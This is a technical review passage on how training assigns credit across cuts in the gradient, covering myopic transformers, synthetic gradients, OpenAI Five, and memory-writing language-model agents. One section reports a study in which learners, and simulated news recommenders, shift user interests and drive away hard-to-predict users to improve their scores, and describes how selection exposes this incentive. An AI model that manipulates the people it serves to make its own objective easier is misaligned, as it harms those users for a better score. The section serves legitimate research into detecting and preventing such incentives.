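This is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 comparison because the Pythia models had already gone through ordinary pretraining. They started with whatever prepared features they had learned there, and the further training covered only about 640 million tokens. Part of the measured gap may come from disrupting a finished model, which may do more harm in larger models.

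Earlier experiments at Conjecture had similar results. According to *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, the team trained four ordinary and four myopic transformers, with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on the same data and tuned the training settings separately for each architecture. The smallest myopic model performed only minimally worse than its ordinary counterpart, and the gap grew with scale. But the post describes the runs as informal and not strong evidence, and it gives no figures.

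Wu and colleagues also measured the two parts of the gradient in saved versions of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The part from each position's own loss was consistently larger than the part from losses at later positions. But Merin's results on looped transformers showed that the size of a missing gradient is a poor guide to how much worse a model performs without it.

### Credit through shared weights

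In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn repeated myopic training on other tasks and identified a third way for a model to acquire features that are useless at the current position, which they call *circuit sharing*. When a feature is useless at one position but useful at another, training at the second position improves the weights that compute it. Because every position uses the same weights, the feature also appears at the first. This can happen even in a myopic model, because the improvement comes from the second position's own loss.

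In one of Rofin and colleagues' tasks, a model reads ten random symbols and then has to produce the most common one. Models represented the most common symbol while reading, even though tracking it doesn't help predict the random symbols. Rofin and colleagues blocked circuit sharing by giving the two halves of the sequence separate weights. The representation was most fragile when they also blocked the gradient from later losses, and restoring either route strengthened it.

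Shared weights can't replace the missing gradient on every task. In a harder version, the model had to produce the symbol that most often followed the letter A. In the natural solution, each position first records whether the previous symbol was A, and later positions then collect the symbols from the positions where it was. Ordinary models predicted the first output symbol correctly at least 99% of the time. Myopic models did so only 76% of the time, with or without shared weights.

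Rofin and colleagues also trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. At any point in a game, some pieces don't affect which moves are legal next. The model still represents them, but less reliably than the others. To find out why, they measured how far each part of the gradient moved these representations toward their final form. For the pieces that didn't affect the next move, the contribution of the position's own loss was indistinguishable from zero. Later losses and shared weights both made positive contributions, and that of shared weights was probably larger.

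On short children's stories, the loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap of 0.76 is more than six times the gap Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2, although Rofin and colleagues used far smaller models. The gap may be larger because they placed the stop-gradient after the keys and values instead of before them, which also kept later losses from training how the model turns old states into keys and values. Their models also trained for only 1,000 steps, on different text, so the two gaps aren't directly comparable.

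Probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from both kinds of model, so the larger gap didn't come from a failure to learn grammar. In the ordinary model, the gradient from later losses mattered more for a feature that tracked a passage's position in the original story, at least in the middle layers.

### Looking ahead without training to prepare

Researchers can often predict words several tokens ahead from a model's internal state, which looks like evidence that the model prepares for them. Rofin and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. They removed features one at a time and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. They then trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places further on. The map relied less on features with mainly delayed effects than on those with mainly immediate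 effects. They take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. However, they tested only the finished model, and a feature that has mainly immediate effects at the end of training may have developed for a different reason.

Planning a later word can also help with the next one. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" instead of "a", a model must anticipate "accountant". Models with up to 1.7 billion parameters always predicted "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model was right in more than 80% of the cases that needed "an". Disabling its internal features for the planned word lowered its accuracy on those cases.

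This kind of planning grows with scale, but it isn't pre-caching in Wu and colleagues' sense, because anticipating "accountant" improves the next prediction. A model could in principle learn to do it from that prediction's loss alone. Hanna and Ameisen found little planning over longer distances. When the models completed rhyming couplets, they often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned the rest of the line around it.

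### Giving storage and prediction separate positions

If preparing for later tokens interferes with predicting the next one, a model should improve when separate positions handle the two tasks. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) tests this by inserting an extra position after every token. The extra position makes the prediction, and only nearby later positions can read it. All later positions can read the token's own position, which serves mainly as storage. Gradients from later losses still flow back to earlier positions.

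This lowered the loss by 0.042 in a model with 53 million parameters and by 0.068 in one with 1.7 billion. But the extra positions also give the model more computation before each prediction. In a control with the same amount of computation, the extra position both made the prediction and served as long-term storage. Separating prediction from storage lowered the loss by about 0.02 relative to this control at every size, so the larger gain in larger models seems to come from the added computation. The 0.02 is about what the local myopic GPT-2 gained by not having to prepare for later tokens, although the data and models differ.

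### Restoring credit to the writer

A recent experiment on video restores a gradient that the usual method cuts. The models generate a video a few frames at a time, storing keys and values for finished frames and reading them when generating later ones. The standard method, Self Forcing, detaches both the keys and the values, so later losses train the model to read them but not to write them, and nothing corrects the writing if changes to the shared weights harm it.

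Keeping the whole chain of gradients required more memory than was available. *Self Gradient Forcing* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead generates the video once without gradients and saves the frames. It then recomputes the keys and values from the saved frames in a single parallel pass with gradients. A later loss can now adjust how the model encodes earlier frames, but it still gives no credit for what those frames contain, because the saved frames stay fixed. Training took about 13% longer than with Self Forcing.

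All the models trained on five-second windows, and at five seconds the two methods produced videos of similar quality. At 60 and 240 seconds, restoring the gradient improved most automatic measures, including the consistency of the subject's appearance. The main exception was the amount of motion, which was often lower. Zhuang and colleagues attribute Self Forcing's higher motion scores to scene jumps and distorted objects. In more than 1,900 blind comparisons of the longer videos, judgments favoured the restored gradient over Self Forcing by a margin of 30 to 49 percentage points, depending on the setting.

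## How predicted value and selection bring credit back across a cut

Zhuang and colleagues restored a path for credit in their video models by recomputing the stored keys and values with gradients. Other methods leave the cut in place and still use later results to adjust earlier computation. They can predict the gradient that would have crossed the boundary, reward an earlier action for what followed it, or copy whole models that did well over a longer period.

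### Predicting the gradient at the boundary

Truncated BPTT treats the gradient arriving from later windows as zero. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2016), in *Decoupled Neural Interfaces using Synthetic Gradients*, replaced the zero with an estimate. A small network m takes the state at the end of a window and outputs a *synthetic gradient*, a prediction of how each number in that state will affect all later losses. At a boundary, the backward equation becomes

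δ̂(t) = m(s(t)) + ∂ℓ(t)/∂s, if t is a multiple of L

and it stays the same at all other steps. Training goes like this:

1. Run the network through a window and compute the prediction m(s(L)) from its final state.
2. Start the backward pass from that prediction and update the network's parameters.
3. Run the next window, and start its backward pass from the prediction at its own far end.
4. Continue that backward pass to the boundary between the two windows. The result is a better estimate of the gradient there, because it includes the second window's actual losses.
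5. Train m to bring its earlier prediction closer to this estimate.

The target in step 5 is itself partly a prediction. This technique, called bootstrapping, lets credit travel further than one window. Once m can predict how a state affects the second window, the first window's updates take that effect into account. As m learns to predict third-window losses at the second boundary, its targets at the first boundary start to include those losses too.

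In the two-parameter example, with a = 0.9 and a target of 1 at step 4, the gradient of the final loss with respect to the carried state h is 0.81 × (0.81h − 1). A linear predictor could learn this gradient exactly. At h = 0.9 it would output −0.220, and multiplying by 0.9, the effect of b on the carried state, gives −0.198. This is the full gradient of the final loss with respect to b, which truncation had set to zero. It would outweigh the +0.081 from the penalty on large states, so training would again increase b.

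### How much further the networks learned

Jaderberg and colleagues tested the method on LSTMs with very short windows. In the Copy task, the network reads a string of characters and then reproduces it. In Repeat Copy, it also reads a number and reproduces the string that many times. Whenever a network's average error fell below 0.15 bits, they made the task longer. The table gives the length, in steps, of the longest task each network solved.

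| Task and window length | Truncated BPTT | With predicted gradients | With predicted gradients and an extra task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, 3 steps | 8 | 14 | 17 |
| Copy, 5 steps | 8 | 18 | 18 |
| Repeat Copy, 3 steps | 5 | 33 | 59 |
| Repeat Copy, 5 steps | 23 | 59 | 59 |

The extra task was to predict the synthetic gradient one window ahead, which gave the LSTM another reason to carry long-range information.

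The Copy results show how far credit travelled better than the Repeat Copy results do. Jaderberg and colleagues count N + 3 steps for a string of N characters, so with three-step windows the longest string grew from 5 characters to 11, or 14 with the extra task. For Repeat Copy, they multiply N by the number of repetitions before adding 3. A length of 59 could therefore mean 8 characters repeated 7 times, with the network using each character about every 8 steps. Each use provides a nearby error signal for keeping the character until the next one.

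The gains on text were small. On the Penn Treebank, an LSTM trained with five-step windows, predicted gradients and the extra task reached 1.35 bits per character. This matched an LSTM trained with 20-step windows and took 58% of the data. But even two-step windows without predictions scored 1.39, so long-range credit made little difference here.

In another experiment, one network wrote messages for another to read. Network A read a stream of handwritten digits and reported every four steps how many were odd. Network B ran once every four steps, received a message from A, and had to report how many 3s had appeared over the last 16 steps. A's task did not require it to distinguish 3s from other odd digits. When the experimenters cut the gradient between the networks, B performed poorly. With predicted gradients at the cut, A learned to send useful messages, and B became about as accurate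 as when they trained the two networks as one.

### What the carried state must contain

A prediction can only use the information available at the boundary. Suppose that in the two-parameter example the first input is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the target at step 4 equals that input, and b starts at 0. The network then writes nothing into the state, so the carried state is 0 for both inputs. The full gradient for b is −0.729, so full BPTT would train the network to start writing the input into the state. At the boundary, the true gradient is −0.81 after an input of +1 and +0.81 after an input of −1. A predictor that has only the state receives the same value in both cases, so its best estimate is the average of the two gradients, which is zero, and b gets no credit.

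If b is slightly above zero, the sign of the state identifies the input, so the predictor can learn the right gradient for each case. Predicted gradients can therefore strengthen a faint trace of the input more easily than they can restore one that training has erased. Jaderberg and colleagues also let the predictor take extra information during training, such as a label. Giving it the original input would solve the problem here even at b = 0.

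Czarnecki, Świrszcz and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Synthetic Gradients and Decoupled Neural Interfaces*, proved that training with synthetic gradients converges in linear and deep linear feed-forward networks, which have no recurrence. On practical problems, they found that it led to very different internal representations from ordinary backpropagation. *BP(λ)* (2024) adapted TD(λ), a reinforcement learning method for learning value estimates, to learn synthetic gradients online.

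### Rewards that reach back to an action

In reinforcement learning, the *return* from step t adds up the rewards that the agent, the system choosing the actions, receives from then on:

G(t) = r(t) + γ · r(t+1) + γ² · r(t+2) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count less. A *value estimate* V(t) is the agent's prediction of the average return from its present state.

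The policy π gives the probability of each action. A common way to improve it, the policy gradient, changes the parameters in proportion to

Σ [G(t) − V(t)] · ∂ log π(a(t) | s(t))/∂θ

where a(t) is the action the agent took at step t. The derivative points in the direction that makes this action more probable. The bracket determines the size and sign of the change: if the return was better than expected, the action becomes more probable, and if it was worse, less probable. The reward enters as a plain number, so no gradient has to pass back through the game or the world. A reward that comes thousands of steps after an action can still change the probability of that action.

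If the agent is a recurrent network, the derivative also runs back through earlier hidden states. Truncated BPTT limits how far back it runs but leaves the bracket unchanged. The span of rewards used to credit an action therefore doesn't depend on how many steps the gradient covers.

Suppose an agent sees a sign pointing left or right, walks along a corridor for 100 steps, and earns a reward if it then turns the way the sign pointed. Its windows are 16 steps long. The reward credits the turn and the earlier decisions to keep walking. It also trains how the network uses its state at the junction. But it doesn't train the computation that stored the sign's direction, because the gradient from the turn stops at most 15 steps back.

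| Earlier computation | Later result | Does it get credit? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an action | Reward in a later window | Yes, through the return |
| Changing the hidden state | An action in the same window, and the rewards that follow it | Yes, through the gradient and the return |
| Changing the hidden state | An action in a later window | No |

If an agent instead wrote the direction on a note, training could use the return to credit the writing, because writing is an action.

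The value estimate can indirectly help the hidden state retain information. Agents often compute the estimate from the same state as the policy and train it to predict the return, so training within each window favors retaining whatever predicts later rewards. Remembering which way the sign pointed would improve the value estimates all along the corridor if left turns earned more reward than right turns, but not if both earned the same. The asymmetrical and symmetrical grammars of the 1991 experiments differed in much the same way.

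### Two seconds of gradient and fourteen minutes of reward

The two spans were far apart in OpenAI Five, which learned to play the video game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the system, which was built around an LSTM with 4,096 units. It chose an action every 0.133 seconds, or about 20,000 times in a typical 45-minute game. It was trained by truncated BPTT with windows of 16 steps, which cover 2.1 seconds of play.

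They measured the span of rewards by a horizon

H = d/(1 − γ)

where d is the length of a step, 0.133 seconds. Over the course of training they raised H from 60 to 840 seconds. The final value corresponds to a γ of about 0.99984 and to 6,300 steps, nearly 400 times the window.

OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019 and then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 public games. To test the effect of the horizon, Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued training it with different horizons. Longer horizons raised its win rate against the starting agent, with diminishing gains, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes). They conclude that training could assign credit accurately over these periods. A second agent, whose horizon never exceeded 360 seconds, won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five, so increasing the horizon to 840 seconds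 wasn't necessary for that level of play.

Most of this credit did not come directly from distant rewards. The machines that played the games sent data for training in segments of 256 steps, about 34 seconds, long before most games had ended. Berner and colleagues also used Generalized Advantage Estimation, which replaces the bracket in the policy gradient with

A(t) = Σ (γλ)^k · [r(t+k) + γ · V(t+k+1) − V(t+k)], for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on

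Each term in square brackets measures how much better a step turned out than the value estimate predicted. With λ = 0.95, the weight on these terms falls to 44% after 16 steps and to about two millionths after 256. An action that wins a battle ten minutes later therefore gets its credit mainly because it raises the value estimate within seconds. The estimate has to learn from other games which situations lead to victory.

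Berner and colleagues trained a separate prediction of the game's winner in a similar way. Only the last segment of a game contains the result, so for every earlier segment they used the model's prediction at the end of that segment as the label. Over many games, information about results moved back one segment at a time. Early in training, the predictions gave some indication of which situations led to a win, and they kept improving.

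Value estimates and synthetic gradients both use predictions to carry credit past the end of the data. The policy gradient uses a value estimate, which is a number, to judge whether an action worked out well, while a synthetic gradient also indicates how to change each part of the state. Jaderberg and colleagues point out that one could obtain a synthetic gradient by differentiating a value-like prediction with respect to the state, but the standard policy gradient doesn't do this at the window boundary.

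OpenAI Five is thus strong evidence that actions can get credit over minutes when the gradient covers two seconds, but much weaker evidence about learning what to remember. The network received about 16,000 numbers describing the game at every step, so it had access to much of what mattered without remembering it. Berner and colleagues also kept the 16-step window in all the configurations they list, so we can't tell from their results what a longer window would have added.

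### When recurrent agents can't ignore old inputs

In *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning with Memoroids*, Morad, Lu and colleagues (2024) studied how truncation affects an agent's value estimates. In their main test, the agent's reward depended only on the last ten observations. They divided the experience into ten-step segments, long enough to cover every relevant observation, and trained four kinds of recurrent model. Then they measured how sensitive the value estimate at the end of an episode was to each earlier observation.

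A model that had learned the task well would have been barely sensitive to observations more than ten steps old. In one model, Fast and Forgetful Memory, those observations accounted for roughly 90% of the total sensitivity. Old inputs could still influence the model, and training had not removed that influence.

Morad and colleagues conclude that truncation degrades recurrent value estimates. In their control, old observations also affected the estimates of models trained with gradients through whole episodes, which weakens this conclusion, although those models' policies tended to generalize better. Their formula for the truncated gradient computes each segment's loss from that segment's inputs alone, which implies that each segment starts from a fresh state. The trained models then carried their states through about 100 steps, ten times as many as in training. Unfamiliar states may therefore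 be part of the problem, as in the Mamba-2 experiments of Buitrago Ruiz and Gu.

Training on whole episodes improved performance. Morad and colleagues compared it with training on segments of 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps, using nine tasks and ten runs per setting. Agents learned faster from whole episodes in nearly every combination of task and model. The gap was smaller on a pole-balancing task that required only two steps of memory.

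Segments also leave less real data in each batch, because short ones are padded with zeros to full length. Longer segment lengths require more padding but still always did better than shorter ones. Morad and colleagues infer that the gradient error mattered more than the lost data. But a longer segment also gives the model more of the past to read, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient error.

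### Selecting among whole learners

An outer loop can bring back credit without estimating a gradient or assigning a reward to any particular step. For example, three copies of the two-parameter network with a = 0.9 and b equal to 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 have total losses over the four steps of 0.113, 0.077 and 0.066, with the penalty on large states at step 2 included. The truncated gradient lowers b in all three, but selecting the copy with the lowest total loss would keep the one with the highest b.

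In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether such selection can undo myopic training. They were concerned about systems that improve their scores by changing the data they will receive later. For example, a news recommender could become more accurate by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict.

They distinguish three properties of an incentive. It is *present* if a behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is *revealed* if the learner would acquire the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*. In the two-parameter example, the incentive to write a stronger signal is present, but truncated BPTT hides it.

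A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the behaviour is too hard to learn or because of chance, which makes a negative result in a complicated setting hard to interpret. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tests simple enough that they would expect a learner to pursue any revealed incentive.

In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, both with an average of zero. The best prediction for the current step is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero on the next step. Such a prediction raises the expected squared error by at least 0.25 now and lowers it on the next step by the variance of the first number. A learner fails the test if it accepts the larger error now to reduce the next one.

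The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. Its rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point now and subtracts a full point on the next step, so an agent that always defects gets −½ per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so that the policy gradient credited each action only with its immediate reward. An agent trained this way should defect, and it fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

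The outer loop used population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At fixed intervals of training steps, it replaces the worst 20% of learners with copies of learners from the best 20%, including their parameters, and then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate.

Without the outer loop, the learners passed both tests and almost never showed the far-sighted behaviour. With it, they often failed when the population was large and the interval short. Krueger and colleagues had expected this, since a large population is more likely to contain an unusually far-sighted learner and a short interval gives selection more chances to copy it. The loss, rewards and discount factor were the same with and without selection.

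These results show that selection can reveal an incentive that myopic training hides. The setting makes this easy, because the prisoner's dilemma policy has a single parameter and random variation readily produces cooperators. Selection would probably need far more learners or time to find a behaviour that requires many weights to change together.

### Why selection on a single step can favour cooperation

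Population-based training ranked learners only by their performance on the last step of each interval. It still produced cooperation when the interval was one step long, so adding up rewards over a longer period can't fully explain the cooperation.

A learner's present behaviour is also correlated with its past behaviour. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to get 0, while a habitual defector gets −½. Selection on the present reward therefore favours habitual cooperators, even though any agent could gain half a point by defecting now.

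Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that always cooperate until one switches to defecting. The defector gets ½, and selection copies it over one of the others. On the next step the copy also gets ½, because the agent it replaced had just cooperated, while the original defector gets −½. If we continue the example, both defectors then get −½ and the three cooperators get 0, so selection starts replacing the defectors. A few steps later all five cooperate again, at least if the agents don't also learn from their own rewards.

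To test whether a longer period can also produce cooperation, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer policy gradient that maximized the total reward over each interval. Agents then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step. Either mechanism can therefore lead agents to cooperate even when their discount factor is zero.

### Cooperation without an outer loop

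Q-learning failed the prisoner's dilemma test in some runs even without an outer loop. This method estimates how good each action is, called its Q-value, and usually takes the action with the higher Q-value. With a discount factor of zero, the Q-value is the average immediate reward the action has earned. The agent could not observe its previous action, so it had one Q-value for cooperating and one for defecting. It chose at random on 10% of steps.

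If the agent's previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, whatever it did next, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −½, and the agent would correctly learn to defect. But the agent usually repeats itself, so most of its cooperations follow cooperation and earn 0, and most of its defections follow defection and earn −½. The average reward for each action therefore mixes the effect of that action with the effect of the previous one.

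This can set off a cycle. While the agent mostly cooperates, an occasional random defection earns ½ and raises the estimate for defecting. If that estimate overtakes the one for cooperating, the agent starts to defect regularly. Each defection after the first earns −½, so the estimate soon falls and the agent goes back to cooperating. In the failed runs, both estimates stayed close to −0.07.

The agent learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs and to defect in the others. In some longer runs, the cooperation persisted for 50,000 steps. However, Krueger and colleagues had to set up the starting conditions by giving the agent one artificial memory of defecting and getting −½, and having it start as if it had just cooperated. Without such a start, it always learned to defect. The result shows that a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but not that Q-learning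 often behaves this way.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping* to hide the incentives again. They run as many copies of the environment as there are learners and move every learner to the next copy after each step. A learner that cooperates in one copy loses half a point, and the next learner to arrive there gets the benefit. If there are more copies than steps in an interval, no learner returns to a copy before the next round of selection.

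This interferes with both mechanisms. A learner can't receive the later reward for its own sacrifice, and its present action no longer indicates what happened in its environment on the previous step. Under population-based training, cooperating also helps a competitor, which makes the cooperator less likely to be copied.

In both tests, context swapping reduced the far-sighted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, and none of the Q-learning runs ended in majority cooperation. Context swapping was less reliable with small populations and short intervals. With 10 learners and selection after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

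It did not work in a simulation of news recommendation, where a network learned to predict which of ten types of article a user would click. The network's choice for the top position affected the users. Seeing an article raised a user's interest in that type, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders at a time and selected among them by accuracy every ten steps.

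With selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but the user base and the users' interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. Better predictions alone could explain some of this, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders of equal accuracy. In that comparison, selection was associated with more change above about 60% accuracy and less change below it. They infer that only fairly capable learners can exploit the incentive. Users changed even without selection because every recommendation in the simulation influenced them.

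Context swapping had no significant effect on how fast or how far the users changed under selection. Without selection, it mainly made learning harder. The method assumes that the copies of the environment remain similar, but each group of users changed differently in response to its recommendations. A recommender that moved to another copy therefore met users with different interests, and its earlier predictions might no longer be right for them.

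## Written memory: the reward, not the gradient, decides what gets credit

Writing a note is an action, so a later reward can credit it even when the gradient doesn't reach back that far. This matters for language models that keep notes, because no gradient passes through text.

### Why a stop-gradient on text changes nothing

A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token and drawing one of them. Backpropagation measures how a result changes when a parameter changes very slightly. A slight change in a parameter shifts the probabilities slightly, but the drawn token either stays the same or becomes a different token, so no gradient passes through the draw. In a later session, the model receives the note as fixed tokens. A loss in that session can train how the model reads the note, but its gradient doesn't reach the computation that wrote the note, so adding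 a stop-gradient there would have no effect.

Some external memories let gradients through. *Neural Turing Machines* (2014), from Google DeepMind, connects a network to a memory that is differentiable end to end, so an error at a later read can adjust an earlier write. A stop-gradient between the write and the read would block that adjustment.

With text, the policy gradient has to do this work, so everything depends on which rewards the training counts toward the written tokens.

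### Memory writes as actions

Researchers trained agents to write to external memory long before language models could keep notes. *Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, 1999) gave an agent a memory bit that it could set or clear. The agent had no other memory, so it chose each action from the bit and its current observation.

In one of their tasks, a cart drives from an unloading point to a loading point and back, and earns a reward on its return. It can't sense whether it is loaded, and the places in between look alike, so its observations there don't show which way to go. One bit of memory is enough if the cart sets it at the unloading point, clears it at the loading point, and drives right while it is set and left while it is clear.

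Setting the bit takes a time step. If later rewards count for less, each write slightly reduces the value of the rewards that follow it, and its benefit comes only at the end of the trip. Peshkin and colleagues point out that most algorithms can avoid this reduction by not discounting across memory actions.

Peshkin and colleagues compared two learning algorithms, SARSA and VAPS, on versions of this task with five locations. Both worked best with credit from the whole trip. VAPS can combine the total reward with a second criterion, which penalizes inconsistency between successive value estimates, but they found that criterion "not at all useful" here. With one loading point, most runs of either algorithm reached the shortest possible trip of nine steps. When they added a second loading point with a penalty for using it, VAPS still came close to the best policy, but SARSA did not. SARSA assigned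 equal blame to every choice on a failed trip, while VAPS assigned more to choices the cart had made more often than expected.

Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*, trained a network that moved along a memory tape one cell at a time and stored a list of numbers in each cell. Backpropagation could train the stored numbers because they were continuous, but the moves were discrete and had to be trained with Reinforce, a policy-gradient method. The network learned simple tasks such as reversing a sequence, but success depended heavily on its design, and training needed three techniques for reducing noise. The contents of a text note are also discrete, so the reward has to train what the model writes as well as where it writes.

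### One final reward for every rewrite

*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to read documents far longer than their context. The model reads a document in chunks of 5,000 tokens. After each chunk it rewrites a memory of up to 1,024 tokens, and the next chunk begins in a fresh context that contains only the question, the memory and the new text. At the end the model answers from the question and the memory alone.

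The model is rewarded only for a correct final answer. It makes several attempts at each question, and an attempt's credit is its reward minus the average reward across those attempts. Yu and colleagues apply this credit equally to every memory the model wrote during the attempt. A rewrite that dropped a crucial fact therefore gets the same credit as one in the same attempt that had nothing to save, but over many attempts useful memories should get more credit on average.

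The table gives accuracy on questions whose answers lie among irrelevant passages. Yu and colleagues started from the language model Qwen2.5, whose long-context version accepts up to a million tokens.

| Model with 14 billion parameters | 7,000 tokens | 112,000 | 896,000 | 3.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemAgent | 80.5% | 81.3% | 75.8% | 71.1% |
| Qwen2.5, long-context version | 60.2% | 50.0% | 0% | – |
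| Qwen2.5 | 75.0% | 44.5% | 2.3% | – |

The training documents were about 60,000 tokens long, or 12 chunks, while a document of 3.5 million tokens has 700 chunks. Yu and colleagues also tested the procedure without reinforcement learning. It still beat the ordinary models on the long documents, though its accuracy fell substantially as the documents got longer. A model can therefore write useful notes without receiving any credit for them. On a set of shorter, denser texts, the procedure without this training helped little or hurt performance.

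MemAgent's task is easier than most note-writing because it has the question while it reads. *MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that has to search for its information and works on several questions at once. At each turn, the agent writes an internal state, which combines notes and reasoning, and then issues a search. After the agent writes the next internal state, the program deletes the previous state, search and results.

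For training, Zhou and colleagues join all the turns into one long record, with a mask that limits each token to the context the agent had when it wrote that token. The agent loses its old context, but the reward for correct final answers can still credit every earlier state. No part of the reward measures the quality of the notes.

The agent was trained on pairs of questions and tested on up to 16 at a time. With 16, it answered an average of 1.97 correctly, compared with 0.57 for a Qwen2.5 model twice its size that kept its whole history. The agent's largest context was about 1,040 tokens, compared with 3,840 for the larger model. A Qwen2.5 model of the agent's size, using the same deletion procedure but without this training, averaged 0.40 correct answers. Training also taught the agent to search and reason, so the gain can't be attributed to better notes alone, and fewer than 2 correct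 answers out of 16 is a poor score.

*MemPO* (2026) criticizes MEM1 for having no explicit objective for memory, which can leave its notes suboptimal, and adds a separate reward for them. A final reward credits notes whether or not they helped.

### Matching rewards to particular writes

*Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang et al., 2025) trained a model to maintain a bank of short entries about long conversations. For each new piece of information, the model can add an entry, update one, delete one or do nothing. A second model then answers a question from the resulting bank, and the first is rewarded if the answer exactly matches the correct one. The second model stays fixed during this stage, so any improvement in its answers must come from changes to the bank.

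In one conversation, Andrew adopts a dog named Buddy and later another named Scout. The untrained model treated the second adoption as contradicting the first, so it deleted the entry for Buddy and added one for Scout. The trained model updated the entry to include both dogs, although no one had labelled the right operation.

On LoCoMo, a benchmark of conversations that run over many sessions, the full system scored 45.0 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. Mem0, an existing memory system without this training, scored 30.4 with the same Llama model. A version trained only to imitate examples from GPT-5 scored 42.8, which is about 85% of the gain over Mem0. These scores also reflect training of the second model. Rewards from later answers can teach a model what to store, but it can learn much of this by imitating a model that already does it well.

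Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-R2*, extended the approach to conversations of up to 32 sessions, where comparing whole attempts becomes unfair. If one attempt deletes an important entry in session 3, its choices in session 20 start from a worse memory than those in other attempts, yet a single total reward would judge them all together. Their method combines two kinds of credit:

- The *global* score tests the memory after the last session. Each session gets credit for the questions whose evidence appeared in it.
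- The *local* score starts from a saved memory, runs one session several times, and tests the result immediately on the same session's questions.

Both scores include a penalty for letting the memory grow too large. The local comparison is fairer because every attempt starts from the same entries, but it can't show whether a later session will destroy what this one stored.

The global score has a different weakness, which follows from its formula. Suppose session 20 deletes an entry that session 3 wrote. The questions about session 3 then fail, and session 3 loses credit even though it stored the right information. Session 20 loses credit only if its own questions also fail. Matching rewards to the source of the evidence therefore credits the session that stored useful information, but can also penalize that session for a later session's deletion.

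With both kinds of score, F1 on LoCoMo was 49.7, compared with 46.6 for standard training on whole attempts, and the share of required evidence missing from memory fell from 10.2% to 6.7%. The training schedule mattered far more. Yan and colleagues trained on 8 sessions, then 16, then 32. When they started with 32, F1 was only 24.1 and 46.5% of the evidence was missing. Later rewards still reached the early writes, but early mistakes spread through the memory and made the credit too noisy to learn from.

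These designers all deliberately credit earlier writes for later results. Their experiments don't show what would have happened if credit had come from each session alone, because most sessions have no reward of their own. For example, reading a chunk of a document earns no reward until someone asks about it.

### A memory bank that crosses a cut in credit

*Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (Fei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to truncated BPTT with written memory. The model, developed at Tencent, writes entries for several existing memory systems. It processes a conversation in chunks of about ten exchanges and is trained on windows of up to five chunks.

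For each window, the model makes eight attempts from identical copies of the current bank. After an attempt has written all its chunks, a fixed model answers questions from the bank and a judge model scores the answers. The score for the writes in chunk t is

s(t) = recall(t) + 2 · outcome(t) − 0.3 · growth(t)

Recall measures whether the bank contains the answers to questions about facts introduced in chunk t. It also tests whether the model stored things it should have left out, such as greetings. Outcome measures how much the chunk's evidence contributed to answers that combine several chunks. Growth penalizes making the bank too large.

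Training then updates the model, and the bank with the highest total score becomes the starting point for the next window. A mistake from an earlier window can therefore harm later answers, but training can't use those answers to correct the writing that caused it, because credit doesn't cross the boundary between windows. Fei and colleagues list this among their limitations.

The full formula also has a discount factor for recall scores from later chunks, which Fei and colleagues set to zero. Even with that setting, a chunk can get credit for more than its own results, because the outcome score can credit a write in the first chunk for an answer that also needs the fifth chunk.

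On a set of memory benchmarks, the trained model averaged 55.5%, compared with 47.7% for the model it started from and 54.6% for Claude Opus 5, a much more general model from Anthropic. In a memory system it had not trained with, it led Claude by 2.9 points. But before the reinforcement learning, the model had learned from a stronger teacher's token probabilities. Fei and colleagues did not test the parts of the reward separately, so we can't tell from the results how much the cross-chunk credit helped or how much the cut between windows hurt performance.

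### Two sessions and one note

Suppose an agent has two sessions and, at the end of the first, writes a note with probability p = 0.5. Writing the note lowers the reward in session one by 0.1, perhaps because it takes time, and raises the reward in session two by 1.

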